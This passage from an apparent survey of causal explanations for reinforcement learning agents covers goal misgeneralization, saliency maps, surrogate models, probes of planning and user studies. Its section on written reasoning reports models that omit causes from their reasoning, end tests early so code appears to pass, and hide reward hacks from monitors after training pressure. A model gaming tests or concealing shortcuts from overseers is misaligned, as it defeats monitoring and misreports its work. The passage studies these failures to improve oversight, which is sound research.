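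"It wants the coin" would have been an appealing purpose explanation of this agent, because it matches the reward the designers chose and correctly predicts what the agent does on the training levels.

Moving the coin refuted that explanation but left at least two others possible, that the agent was heading right and that it was heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues separated these by letting the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so it was heading right. But the agent's *critic*, the part that estimates future reward and guides the training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and these did not noticeably depend on the coin. Someone inferring the agent's goal from those estimates would have predicted that it would stop at the wall.

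Even the success rate can make an agent seem more interested in coins than it is. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a program that just kept moving or jumping to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin is often on the way. The researchers think the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level they watched, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

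Researchers soon found remedies, and the simplest resemble the maze experiment. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents could find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only its last fifth.

Armstrong and colleagues instead had a program study unrewarded pictures from the new levels and propose two possible goals. After a person picked the right one, the retrained agent got the coin 71.70 per cent of the time. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) analyses the problem mathematically. If situations that separate the two goals are rare enough in training, an agent with the wrong goal can score almost as well as one with the right goal, so ordinary training may not correct it. The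 paper proposes training the agent to minimise its worst expected shortfall from the best possible score, and proves that this guards against the problem.

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built Pong agents whose decisions people could read. These agents turn the screen into a list of objects and the relations between them, such as the distance between two paddles, and then choose an action with a decision tree. In one position, the tree compared the height of the agent's paddle with that of the opponent's paddle and made little use of the ball.

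This works because the computer opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of its paddle and the ball are more than 99 per cent correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide.

The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agents could still see the ball, but their scores fell to the level of random play. The scores of ordinary deep agents, which have no tree to read, fell in the same way. When the researchers removed the opponent from the readable agents' inputs during training, those agents learned to play whether or not the opponent was visible.

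The suspicion came from reading a decision tree, but an experiment was needed to confirm it and to show that the deep agents had the same weakness. This order matters for the view that only experiments reveal causes, because without the tree, researchers might not have thought to hide the paddle.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this kind of test to many other Atari games. They argue that if an agent does badly in a harder version of a game, the extra difficulty may be the cause, so they mostly made the games easier. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and they made the cars stand still. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice on the originals, people did better on 13 of 15 altered games and worse on two. The deep agents usually did much worse. Even the most robust algorithm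 lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

The researchers conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The results make that likely in general, but they don't show which shortcut an agent uses in each game. An agent that fails to cross a road full of parked cars may have been timing its steps by the traffic, or it may respond badly to any screen it hasn't seen before. The Pong experiment is more informative because it tested a specific suspected shortcut.

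### Saliency maps and feature scores

Before anyone hid the opponent, importance maps of the screen already provided an explanation of the deep Pong agents. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is what a sensible player would watch. Blüml and colleagues say this misleads people into thinking the agent attends to everything relevant.

A *saliency map* is a heat map showing which parts of an image most affect a network's output. One way to make it is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how much the output changes, and repeat across the whole image. Another is to calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel.

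*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) points out that these maps involve a kind of intervention, though researchers often group them with correlational explanations. But the intervention is on pixels, and people use the maps to draw conclusions about tunnels, enemies and plans. Blurring a patch doesn't move an enemy, and it produces a picture that the game could never show. A map that highlights the opponent's paddle is also compatible with many explanations. The agent may be using the paddle to decide where to aim, or to work out where the ball is.

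Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with more direct experimental evidence. Some claims would be hard to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

The researchers then tested three hypotheses of their own, using versions of Atari games in which they could move objects around. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A popular claim is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and a saliency map lights up around the tunnel. If the tunnel is the reason, the bright area should follow it when the bricks move sideways. Instead, the brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position, fading when the researchers moved the bricks left and increasing when they moved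 them right.

In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character. The researchers reset the score now and then, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees but left the saliency of the score much the same. Quite surprisingly, the score did matter to the agent, as the map indicated, but the map showed almost nothing about how.

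The third hypothesis came from watching the maps, on which enemies seemed to brighten as they approached the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect. The researchers could have rejected the hypothesis from the measurements alone, without the experiment.

In the Breakout and enemy tests, the researchers measured how the map responded, not what the agent did. The tests therefore removed one piece of evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but did not rule out that it does. To find out whether it does, someone would have to move the tunnel and see where the agent sends the ball.

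Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments. This seems right, and the Pong case fits it well. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the maps as mainly an exploratory tool for studying these agents, and tries to make them more systematic by measuring how an agent's attention changes.

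For inputs that come as a list of features, a common alternative is SHAP. This method takes the difference between a model's output and its average output, and divides it among the inputs. In a model that just adds up weighted inputs, the score of input *i* is

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

where wᵢ is its weight and xᵢ its current value.

The SHAP formula describes whichever model we apply it to, which is a problem if that model is a surrogate fitted to recorded play. Suppose we want to predict how high the Pong agent will place its paddle. The ball and the opponent's paddle are both at height 70, and both have an average height of 50. One surrogate copies the opponent's height, another copies the ball's, and a third averages the two. All three predict 70, and they fit the records about equally well because the two heights are almost always the same. But SHAP gives the ball a score of 0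 in the first, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. Each score is correct for its surrogate, but only the first surrogate describes the agent.

Agreement between several scoring methods is not reassuring either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared SHAP and two similar methods with direct interventions on a small language model processing film reviews. The methods were applied to a small neural network trained on the model's internal features, and their rankings of 116 features correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. SHAP's correlation with the measured size of the features' effects was only 0.28, and none of the three methods reliably predicted their direction.

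The researchers also tested the scores by editing sentences. The scores identified the affected features fairly well when they added an opinion to a neutral sentence (0.79, where 0.5 is chance), but barely better than chance when they deleted a sentence's only opinionated word (0.52). A language model is not a game-playing agent, so this may not carry over. If it does, explanations could miss the cause of actions like building a supply depot, which an agent may do because something is missing.

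### Learning causes from recorded play

The same test applies to causal explanations. The graphs of Yu and colleagues and of *CausalXRL* come from recorded games, and a graph with arrows can be as wrong as a heat map. Both methods try to remove the influence of other variables, using an approach similar to the adjustment formula. This works only under two conditions, which the maze helps to explain.

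The first assumption is that the records include every confounder. If nobody had recorded the floor in the maze, we could not adjust for it and would get only the misleading 0.996. Statisticians call this assumption *conditional ignorability*. It means, roughly, that among moments alike in every recorded respect, the value of the supposed cause is as good as random.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which this assumption fails. Doctors prescribe aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient is gravely ill. If the records omit what the doctors sensed, the treatment appears to harm patients even when it helps them.

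*CausalXRL* makes this assumption and includes elapsed time as a feature to make the assumption more plausible. Including time accounts for numbers that rise together only because the game goes on, but not for a common cause that elapsed time doesn't capture, such as a battle that leads both sides to rebuild.

Researchers can record everything an agent's choice can depend on, namely its inputs, its memory and perhaps some random numbers, but they can't record a doctor's hunch. In MicroRTS, both players can see the full state of the game, but the explainer leaves out the confounders when it replaces that state with a short list of counts that people can understand. Making the graph easier to read may therefore also make it less likely to be causal.

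The other condition is that the records contain enough variety. A complete record of Pong would include the ball and both paddles, so no confounder would be missing. But the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost always at the same height, so the record contains almost no evidence of which one the agent follows. Skilled agents make this worse because they play consistently and avoid many situations. For example, Yu and colleagues' graph lacked the arrow from workers to money because the agent seldom tried to build more workers. Kekić and colleagues avoid this problem for actions by disturbing them at random, which makes their method an experiment.

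The baseline a causal explainer is compared with therefore matters. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from December 2025, also introduces a method called ExplainableSCM and reports that the method's explanations have 82 per cent lower variance than attributions chosen at random. Random scores vary a great deal by design, so almost any fixed rule would have lower variance. Low variance also doesn't make an explanation correct, since a method that blamed the umbrella every day would have no variance and still be wrong about the coffee.

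Yu and colleagues' test in an artificial environment, where they knew the true dependencies, is much better evidence. But it supports their method only in environments that meet its assumptions, and it can't show that six variables are enough for StarCraft II.

### Cheap experiments and their limits

Doctors and economists learn causes from records because experiments on people can be slow, expensive or unethical. Experiments on an agent in a computer game have none of these problems. A researcher can return the simulator to any moment, change one thing and run it from there as often as they like. Blüml and colleagues have made more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games by overwriting values in the games' memory, which adds almost no running time.

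A simulator can also supply the counterfactuals that the action influence model lacks. Déletang and colleagues write the agent and its world as fixed functions of a random seed, the number that determines every chance event. If they change one thing and keep the seed, the randomness is the same in both versions. They don't need to infer the unobserved influences from what happened, because the simulator already contains them.

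Answering the spectator's question about the supply depot takes only a simple experiment in which the agent has three depots instead of one. If it now builds a barracks, "because it had only one depot" is a tested answer. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong, however well it fits the game.

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, automate this kind of test for policies that always choose the same action in the same state. Their program works as follows:

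1. The user lists the variables that describe a state. For a simulated taxi, these are its two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination.
2. Starting from the actual state, the program makes every possible small change, such as moving the taxi by one square or choosing another destination.
3. It asks the policy what it would do in each altered state. Where the action is the same, the program goes on to make further changes from there. Where the action is different, it saves the state.
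4. It reports the saved states that are closest to the original.

In one example, the taxi is next to its passenger, and the trained policy picks the passenger up. Changing the destination does not affect this choice, but moving the taxi or the passenger by one step does. This answer uses no surrogate or graph, so it is exactly right about this policy. A similar search might well have exposed the Pong shortcut even if no one had suspected it, because moving the opponent's paddle would have changed the agent's action more readily than moving the ball.

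But the main weakness of the experimental view is that the program can change only the variables on the user's list, so somebody has to guess what might matter. Déletang and colleagues say that this takes ingenuity and a lot of labour, and that it is unclear how to automate it. The floor of their maze was an easy confounder to spot, but they don't expect most to be so obvious. In large games, the full search may also have to visit a huge number of states, so Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shortened version for such cases.

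Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause that has a backup. A Pong agent might normally follow the opponent's paddle but follow the ball when the paddle is hidden. It would pass the invisible-opponent test, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had never used the paddle. The same problem arises when two stones hit the bottle together, and the solution is again to vary the other circumstances as well.

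An intervention may also change more than the researcher intended. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, a term they borrow from causal modelling. For instance, moving a player's character to another part of the board also changes its distance from every enemy.

Finally, the altered scene may be unlike anything the agent has met. Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that some of the states their program tries could never arise from the original one in play. Under the definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), an explanation that scores inputs is faithful only if the scores predict the effects of interventions *and* the interventions produce states of a kind that the model's training covered. The Pong agents had never seen a screen without an opponent, so their collapse might be partly a reaction to a strange picture. Better evidence comes from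 another version of the game, which keeps all the usual objects on the screen but has the opponent stand still after returning the ball. Blüml and colleagues report that changing the opponent's behaviour also reduces performance.

However, applying the requirement strictly would rule out the most informative experiments. During training, Agent A never saw sand with the pill on the left, and the CoinRun agent never saw a coin in the middle of a level. Those scenes were useful because they were absent from training.

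Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that the results can be hard to interpret. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the agent usually follows colour when colour and shape conflict. It is less clear that colour guided the agent in training, where the two never conflicted and a network could have responded to both.

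Experiments are also much harder to run on an agent outside a simulator. When an agent acts in the real world, or is a proprietary system that outsiders can use only in limited ways, Déletang and colleagues suggest predicting what it would have done from the behaviour of similar agents. That brings back the original problem, because nobody can check the prediction by experiment, and two agents that behave alike may do so for different reasons.

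## Whether the explanation describes the agent or its world

Two agents that play the same game can behave alike for different reasons. A causal model of the game is equally accurate for both, so whether it explains either agent's behavior depends on what the person asking "why?" wants to know. A causal graph can describe the environment, the link from situation to action, or the computation inside the agent's network. The table shows an answer that might be drawn from each kind of graph to a question about the supply depot.

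| What the graph describes | The "why?" it answers | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | Why is building a depot a good idea? | Depots make a larger army possible, and a larger army destroys more of the enemy. |
| The link from situation to action | What about the situation led the agent to build one? | It had one depot. With three, it would have built a barracks. |
| The computation inside the network | How did the network get from the situation to the action? | Activity that tracks the number of depots raised the score for building another. |

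The action influence model describes the environment. Actions appear only as labels on its arrows, so no arrow leads to an action, and the model cannot represent what causes an agent to choose one. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the second paper by Madumal and colleagues, concedes that the action influence model shows "why an action would be a good idea", not why the agent chose it.

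Earlier, the same paper describes the model as capturing relationships in the agent's knowledge about the world. This description is hard to defend because neither drawing the arrows by hand nor fitting the equations to game records tests what the agent has learned.

### The right action for the wrong reason

Two StarCraft II agents could follow different rules for building supply depots. One builds a depot when it has too few for the army it is training. The other builds one every 60 seconds, whatever else is happening. In ordinary games, armies grow at a steady pace, so the two agents build depots at nearly the same moments and win equally often.

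The action influence model would produce the same explanation for both, that the agent wants more depots in order to destroy more of the enemy. This is sound advice for a player, but it is wrong about why the second agent acts. A spectator who believed it would be surprised when the enemy burned down three depots and the agent waited for the minute to end before replacing one. The agent in the maze that followed the floor instead of the pill is a real example. "Going left leads to the pill" was true of the ordinary maze with a grass floor, but it wasn't why that agent went left.

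A defender of the environment model could reply that its answer is true even of the clock-driven agent, in a different sense. Building depots earned rewards in training because depots made larger armies possible, so the causal chain in the game helps explain how the agent acquired its habit. Biologists make a similar distinction. Many birds fly south in autumn because food becomes scarce in winter, but the shortening days prompt them to leave, so day length is a better guide than food supply to when a caged bird will become restless.

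This reasonably defends the answer as history, but it works less well for blunders. If a badly trained agent built its twentieth depot while it had no soldiers, the explanation would still be that it wanted more depots to destroy more units.

### Imitating the agent's choices

To fix this, Madumal and colleagues propose a surrogate decision tree, which they train to imitate the agent and then use to find reasons for its actions. The explanation then describes how the agent's actions depend on its situation, rather than how the environment works. In StarCraft II, the tree predicted 97.4 per cent of the agent's actions, compared with 94.7 per cent for the best version of the older model. In BipedalWalker, which simulates a two-legged robot, it predicted 68.0 per cent, compared with 56.9. The gain was largest in MountainCar, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley (88.7 against 69.7),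 and almost zero in LunarLander (72.8 against 72.1).

The BipedalWalker tree predicts a different action from the agent's on about a third of the robot's steps. On those steps, the tree gives reasons for something the agent didn't do, so they can't be the agent's reasons. The tree's small size doesn't explain the mismatch, because a tree with no size limit still got only 69.3 per cent right.

The StarCraft II figure looks much better, but the tree could be this accurate and still give the wrong cause. Suppose that, for the agent that builds a depot every minute, "the agent has too few depots" and "the minute is up" are either both true or both false in 97 of every 100 recorded moments. A tree that tests only the number of depots will then match the agent 97 per cent of the time, but it will give the wrong reason every time it explains why the agent built a depot. Task prediction measures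 only how often the surrogate agrees with the agent's policy, although the researchers say it measures how faithful the surrogate is to that policy.

A tree might instead identify the clock, but the program would drop it from the explanation because the clock doesn't lie on the causal chain from depots to destroyed units. Madumal and colleagues present this filter as an improvement because it removes variables that are causally irrelevant to the action. But the clock is the whole reason this agent built a depot, and is irrelevant only to what the depot achieves. Filtering an agent's reasons by the causal structure of its world will tend to make any agent look sensible, including those that most need investigating.

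One better repair is to use an agent whose policy is itself a decision tree, like the readable Pong agents. Madumal and colleagues note that such an agent needs no surrogate. Its tree describes the agent's computation as well as its choices. Another better repair is to test the surrogate on altered situations. If researchers gave the clock-driven agent equal numbers of all four combinations (too few depots or enough, and the minute up or not), the tree that checks the number of depots would match the agent's choices only half the time, instead of 97 per cent of the time.

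*CausalXRL* is more careful about what its graphs describe. It presents them as surrogates of the policy's behaviour, which should be faithful to that behaviour over the recorded games but are not meant to recover the agent's internal reasoning. Restricting the aim to recorded games is honest, but the clock and the number of depots are hardest to tell apart in those games.

It also isn't obvious that these graphs describe only the agent. They link counts of units, which depend on both the rules and how the two sides play. In MicroRTS a barracks can produce light, heavy or ranged units, so an arrow from blue barracks to blue ranged units is evidence that blue sometimes produces ranged units. The arrow would probably be missing if blue never did, but it doesn't show what prompts blue to produce them. The researchers go further than their own description of the graphs allows when they interpret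 a chain of arrows as a promising strategy "from the agent's perspective".

### When an agent must have learned the causes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, give the best argument that an explanation of the environment can also describe the agent. They prove that any agent able to cope with a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, whatever its design or training.

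An agent that knows only that umbrellas go along with crowded cafés would wrongly expect crowded cafés if somebody handed out umbrellas on a sunny morning. To be right after every change of this kind, it has to know what affects what.

The proof shows how to extract that knowledge from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent bets each morning on whether the café will be crowded, and wins a point if it is right. It rains on half of all days. The café is crowded on 80 per cent of rainy days and 40 per cent of dry ones, which makes 60 per cent overall. To find out whether the agent knows this, we tell it that we will make it rain with probability q and otherwise keep the café empty. The chance of a crowd is then

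q × 0.8

An agent that makes the best bets will switch from "empty" to "crowded" when 0.8q passes one half, at q = 0.625. If we didn't know the 0.8, we could work it out from where the agent switches, because 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

Next we hand out umbrellas instead of making it rain. Umbrellas don't attract customers, so the chance of a crowd is q × 0.6, and the agent should switch at about 0.83. If it had mistaken umbrellas for a cause as strong as rain, it would switch at 0.625 again. Richens and Everitt's algorithm tests many mixtures of this kind and finds the points at which the best decision changes. It uses these points to rebuild the whole graph of the variables that affect the agent's score, including links between variables that the agent never observes.

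The agent needn't be perfect. Let σ stand for a change to the environment, π for the agent's policy after that change and π* for the best possible policy. The requirement is

E[U | π, σ] ≥ E[U | π*, σ] − δ

for every σ, where U is the score and δ is the *regret*, the most that the agent loses by not being perfect. If δ is zero, the algorithm recovers the graph and its probabilities exactly in almost all environments. (The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable affects how much the score varies but not its average.) A small regret produces errors in proportion, and weak arrows may disappear.

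The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment without further training, although they may know what has changed. The CoinRun agent failed when researchers moved the coin, and the Pong agents failed when the opponent became invisible, so the theorem gives no reason to think that any of them had learned how its game works. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer changes to have learned part of the causal structure, which seems plausible, but they haven't proved it.

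The 2024 theorem also applies only when the agent's decision doesn't change any part of the environment that affects its score. It covers bets, forecasts and diagnoses but not StarCraft II, where every action changes the game. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They prove a similar result for agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as factory robots, and show how to apply it to sequences of decisions.

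In a sequel, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changes of environment with changes of goal. Their agent accepts instructions, each made up of as many as n steps to complete in order. They offer it choices between two goals. A maintenance robot that may either repair a machine or fetch an engineer, for instance, reveals by its choice which of the two is more likely to succeed. From enough such choices they can estimate the probability P that a given action leads to a given next state. The error is at most

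√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here δ is a failure rate, so an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent. For that agent and P = 0.5, the error could be as large as 0.75 when n is 2, which makes the estimate useless. The error is at most 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. An agent that handles long sequences of steps must therefore have learned a good deal about how its world works, even if its training was model-free. But Richens and colleagues also prove that agents whose goals depend only on the next state can make choices that reveal nothing about these probabilities.

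The method was also tested on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

These results imply less about explanations than the papers' titles suggest. A StarCraft II agent that has learned to pursue one reward doesn't accept instructions, so nobody can query it in this way. The model recovered in the sequel gives the probability of each next state, but it isn't a full causal graph, because those probabilities can be the same whichever way an arrow runs between two variables at the same moment.

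Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent might encode the fact that depots make larger armies possible and still build them at fixed times, because that works well enough in ordinary games. The method in their main theorem also recovers how the environment actually works, without the agent's mistakes, but a spectator puzzled by an odd move needs to know what the agent has got wrong. They offer a variant for this purpose. If we assume that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, accurate or not, the same method recovers that model instead.

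### Changing a plan inside the network

Researchers can look inside an agent to find out whether it uses what it has learned. Bush, Chung and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with a model-free agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Good players therefore have to think ahead, and the agent plays as though it does.

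The researchers first guessed that a plan might specify, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. They then trained *linear probes*, which are very simple classifiers, to predict these facts from the network's internal activity. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that a layer of the network holds for that square. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the network had evidently computed something about its own future moves.

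These predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and the agent sometimes seemed to replace a short, blocked route with a longer one. The predicted routes became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before its first move.

All this is still observation, and the routes might have been a by-product of whatever really chose the moves. The researchers therefore changed them. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. A probe provides a vector w for each answer, such as "never" or "down", and adding it to the activity g at a square pushes the network towards that answer:

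g → g + w

The researchers added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route. For comparison, they also added random vectors of similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Same, random vectors | Route of a box | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
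| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in most columns, and their results varied a lot from one vector to another, so almost any disturbance on the short route will sometimes send the agent the other way. The result is clearest for boxes in the third layer, where the gap between 80.6 per cent and the random vectors' 4.1 per cent leaves little doubt that the content of the change mattered.

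This is the strongest evidence so far that a purpose explanation can be literally true of a model-free agent. "It moved up in order to push the box left" describes something in this network, and changing it changes what the agent does. A graph of Sokoban's rules could not provide this explanation, because the rules allow both routes.

This result doesn't show that other agents plan. The network in this study keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, which makes a plan easy to store and find. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from a different type of network and from a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment can learn to plan. The method also finds only the concepts that researchers think to look for, so a probe for "too few depots" would not detect that an agent counts seconds.

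### Agents that write down their reasons

Reinforcement learning has trained some language models to write out their reasoning before they answer, in ordinary sentences that cite causes, weigh alternatives and mention goals. If this text accurately recorded how the model reached its answer, nobody would need a graph, a surrogate or a probe to explain the answer.

Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) by adding a hint about the answer to some questions and looking for cases where the model changed its answer to match. In those cases they knew the hint was one cause of the answer, so they could check whether the written reasoning mentioned it. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint only one time in four on average. The rest of the time, a reader could not have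 told from the reasoning that the hint mattered.

The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows that an explanation can be excellent in form, come from the system itself and still leave out what changed the answer. In this respect, stated reasons are no more reliable than a surrogate tree. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, and a hint is only one kind of cause.

One advantage of a language model's written reasoning over a tree is that it takes part in the computation. The model produces each word from the words before it, including its own reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the answer. Researchers can therefore edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, much as Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban plan.

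A model's written reasoning can also be useful when it is incomplete. Naru News describes work by OpenAI in 2025 on a model that sometimes ended a program's tests early so that the program seemed to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60 per cent of these cases, while one also given its reasoning caught 95 per cent.

How much a model's written reasoning reveals depends on how the model was trained. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google looked for *reward hacks*, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. In the passage, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google reports that signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent during training, while words about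 hacking in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Somebody who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was giving up its shortcuts, when it was probably taking more of them. The run was small, but in a similar Google run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. It is therefore fairly likely that the pressure caused the model's silence about them. So a check of a model's stated reasons may stop being valid after further training, even if the model passed it earlier.

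### Settling the question for one agent

For the agent that built the supply depot, researchers could settle much of the dispute by setting up the same four combinations of depots and clock in a simulator. If the agent builds only when depots are short, whatever the time, then the reason the environment model suggests is also the agent's reason. If it builds only when the minute is up, however many depots it has, the reason is the clock. If either condition is enough, an explanation that names only one will be wrong in cases where only the other is present.

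This shows what the agent responds to, but not whether it builds the depot in order to get a larger army. To test that, researchers would have to find activity in the network that predicts a larger army, change it while leaving the game unchanged, and see whether the agent still builds the depot. If they found no such activity, the question would stay open, since they might have looked for the wrong thing.

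Whether an explanation must describe the agent, and not only its world, depends on what the person using it wants to know. A player who wants to learn from the agent doesn't need to know why it builds depots, because depots make larger armies possible regardless of its reasons. But a spectator who wants to predict what the agent will do after losing three depots needs an explanation of how the agent makes decisions.

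## Whether causal explanations help people predict an agent

Even a causal model that describes only the game might help a spectator predict the agent. A well-trained agent usually does what works, so someone who knows what works can often guess its next move. Researchers have tested this on people in three studies, two with StarCraft II and one with MicroRTS. Causal explanations performed best in all three, but by very different amounts. None of the studies compared them with the same facts presented without the causal links.

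### The 120-person study

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They put 30 people in each of four groups:

- The causal group read explanations from the action influence model, each with a figure of the relevant part of the graph.
- The detailed causal group read explanations from a larger version of the graph, which also included the agent's most basic actions.
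- The relevant-variable group read sentences of the form "Action A is likely to increase relevant variable P", with a graph of states and actions. The template comes from earlier work by Khan, Poupart and Black.
- The no-explanation group only watched the videos.

Each session lasted about 40 minutes. Participants first learned to tell the agent's actions apart. They then watched five clips of the agent playing against the game's built-in opponent, and after each clip they could ask as many questions as they liked about why the agent had or had not taken an action. In the test, they watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. In four of these, the agent's behaviour followed a causal chain that had already come up in training, while the other four required participants to combine chains from different clips.

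A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned nothing, so the maximum over the eight questions was 16. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8. The researchers also rescored the test with no credit for "I don't know".

| Group | Mean score out of 16 | Mean with no credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 10.10 |
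| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 8.93 |
| No explanation | 8.53 | 8.47 |

The two sets of scores are so close that people could have chosen "I don't know" only about six times in 960 answers. Without the credit for that answer, each correct prediction earns 2 points. The causal group therefore got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right (68 per cent) and the no-explanation group got 4.2 (53 per cent), so the explanations helped people make a little more than one extra correct prediction.

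The two lower-scoring groups earned barely more than the 8 points they would have got by saying they didn't know every time. They probably still knew something, since guessing at random would have earned only about 5.3 points if each list offered three actions.

The causal group scored significantly higher than both the no-explanation group (p = 0.006) and the relevant-variable group (p = 0.034). These p-values come from the paper's table. The paper's text swaps them, but the rescored results agree with the table. The 95 per cent interval for the lead over the relevant-variable group runs from 0.1 to 3.8 points, so the true benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly two predictions in eight.

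The detailed causal group did not do significantly better than the no-explanation group (p = 0.097) or the relevant-variable group (p = 0.316), although its graph contained more causal information. It didn't do significantly worse than the causal group either, so the study doesn't establish that the extra detail did harm, but it provides no evidence that adding causal detail helps.

In the causal group, people who asked more questions did not score higher. This counts slightly against the idea that participants learned from the explanations, although people who found the game confusing may have asked more. Self-rated experience of StarCraft II made no significant difference, perhaps because the researchers had simplified the game so much. Participants did slightly worse on the four clips that required them to combine chains.

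Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 5 after each training clip. The causal group gave higher ratings than the relevant-variable group for completeness (by 0.87 points), sufficient detail (1.01) and satisfaction (0.74). The 0.40-point difference in ratings for understanding was not significant. The causal group's ratings were significantly higher than the no-explanation group's only for sufficient detail. Oddly, these figures imply that the relevant-variable group gave lower average ratings than the no-explanation group.

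The groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly on any of the four scales (confident, predictable, reliable and safe). Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need to interact with an agent for longer before they trust it, or that their agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player".

### The 90-person study

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* tested causal explanations again, on three tasks. In the familiar adversarial task, the agent builds a base and attacks the enemy. In the rescue task, the agent uses an aircraft to find a missing unit and bring it home, with an armed unit to help. In the collaborative task, the agent and the participant control separate parts of a map and put up a series of buildings that eventually produces an elite unit.

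Each of the 90 participants did all three tasks, one with no explanation, one with causal explanations and one with distal explanations, which add a predicted later action. So 30 people did each combination of task and explanation. Participants answered four questions per task, choosing from three actions and "I don't know", so someone guessing among the actions would be right a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

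| Task | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Rescue | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Collaborative | 46 | 50 | 81 |

(The paper gives the causal figure for the adversarial task as both 53 and 50 per cent, but only 53 fits its test statistics.)

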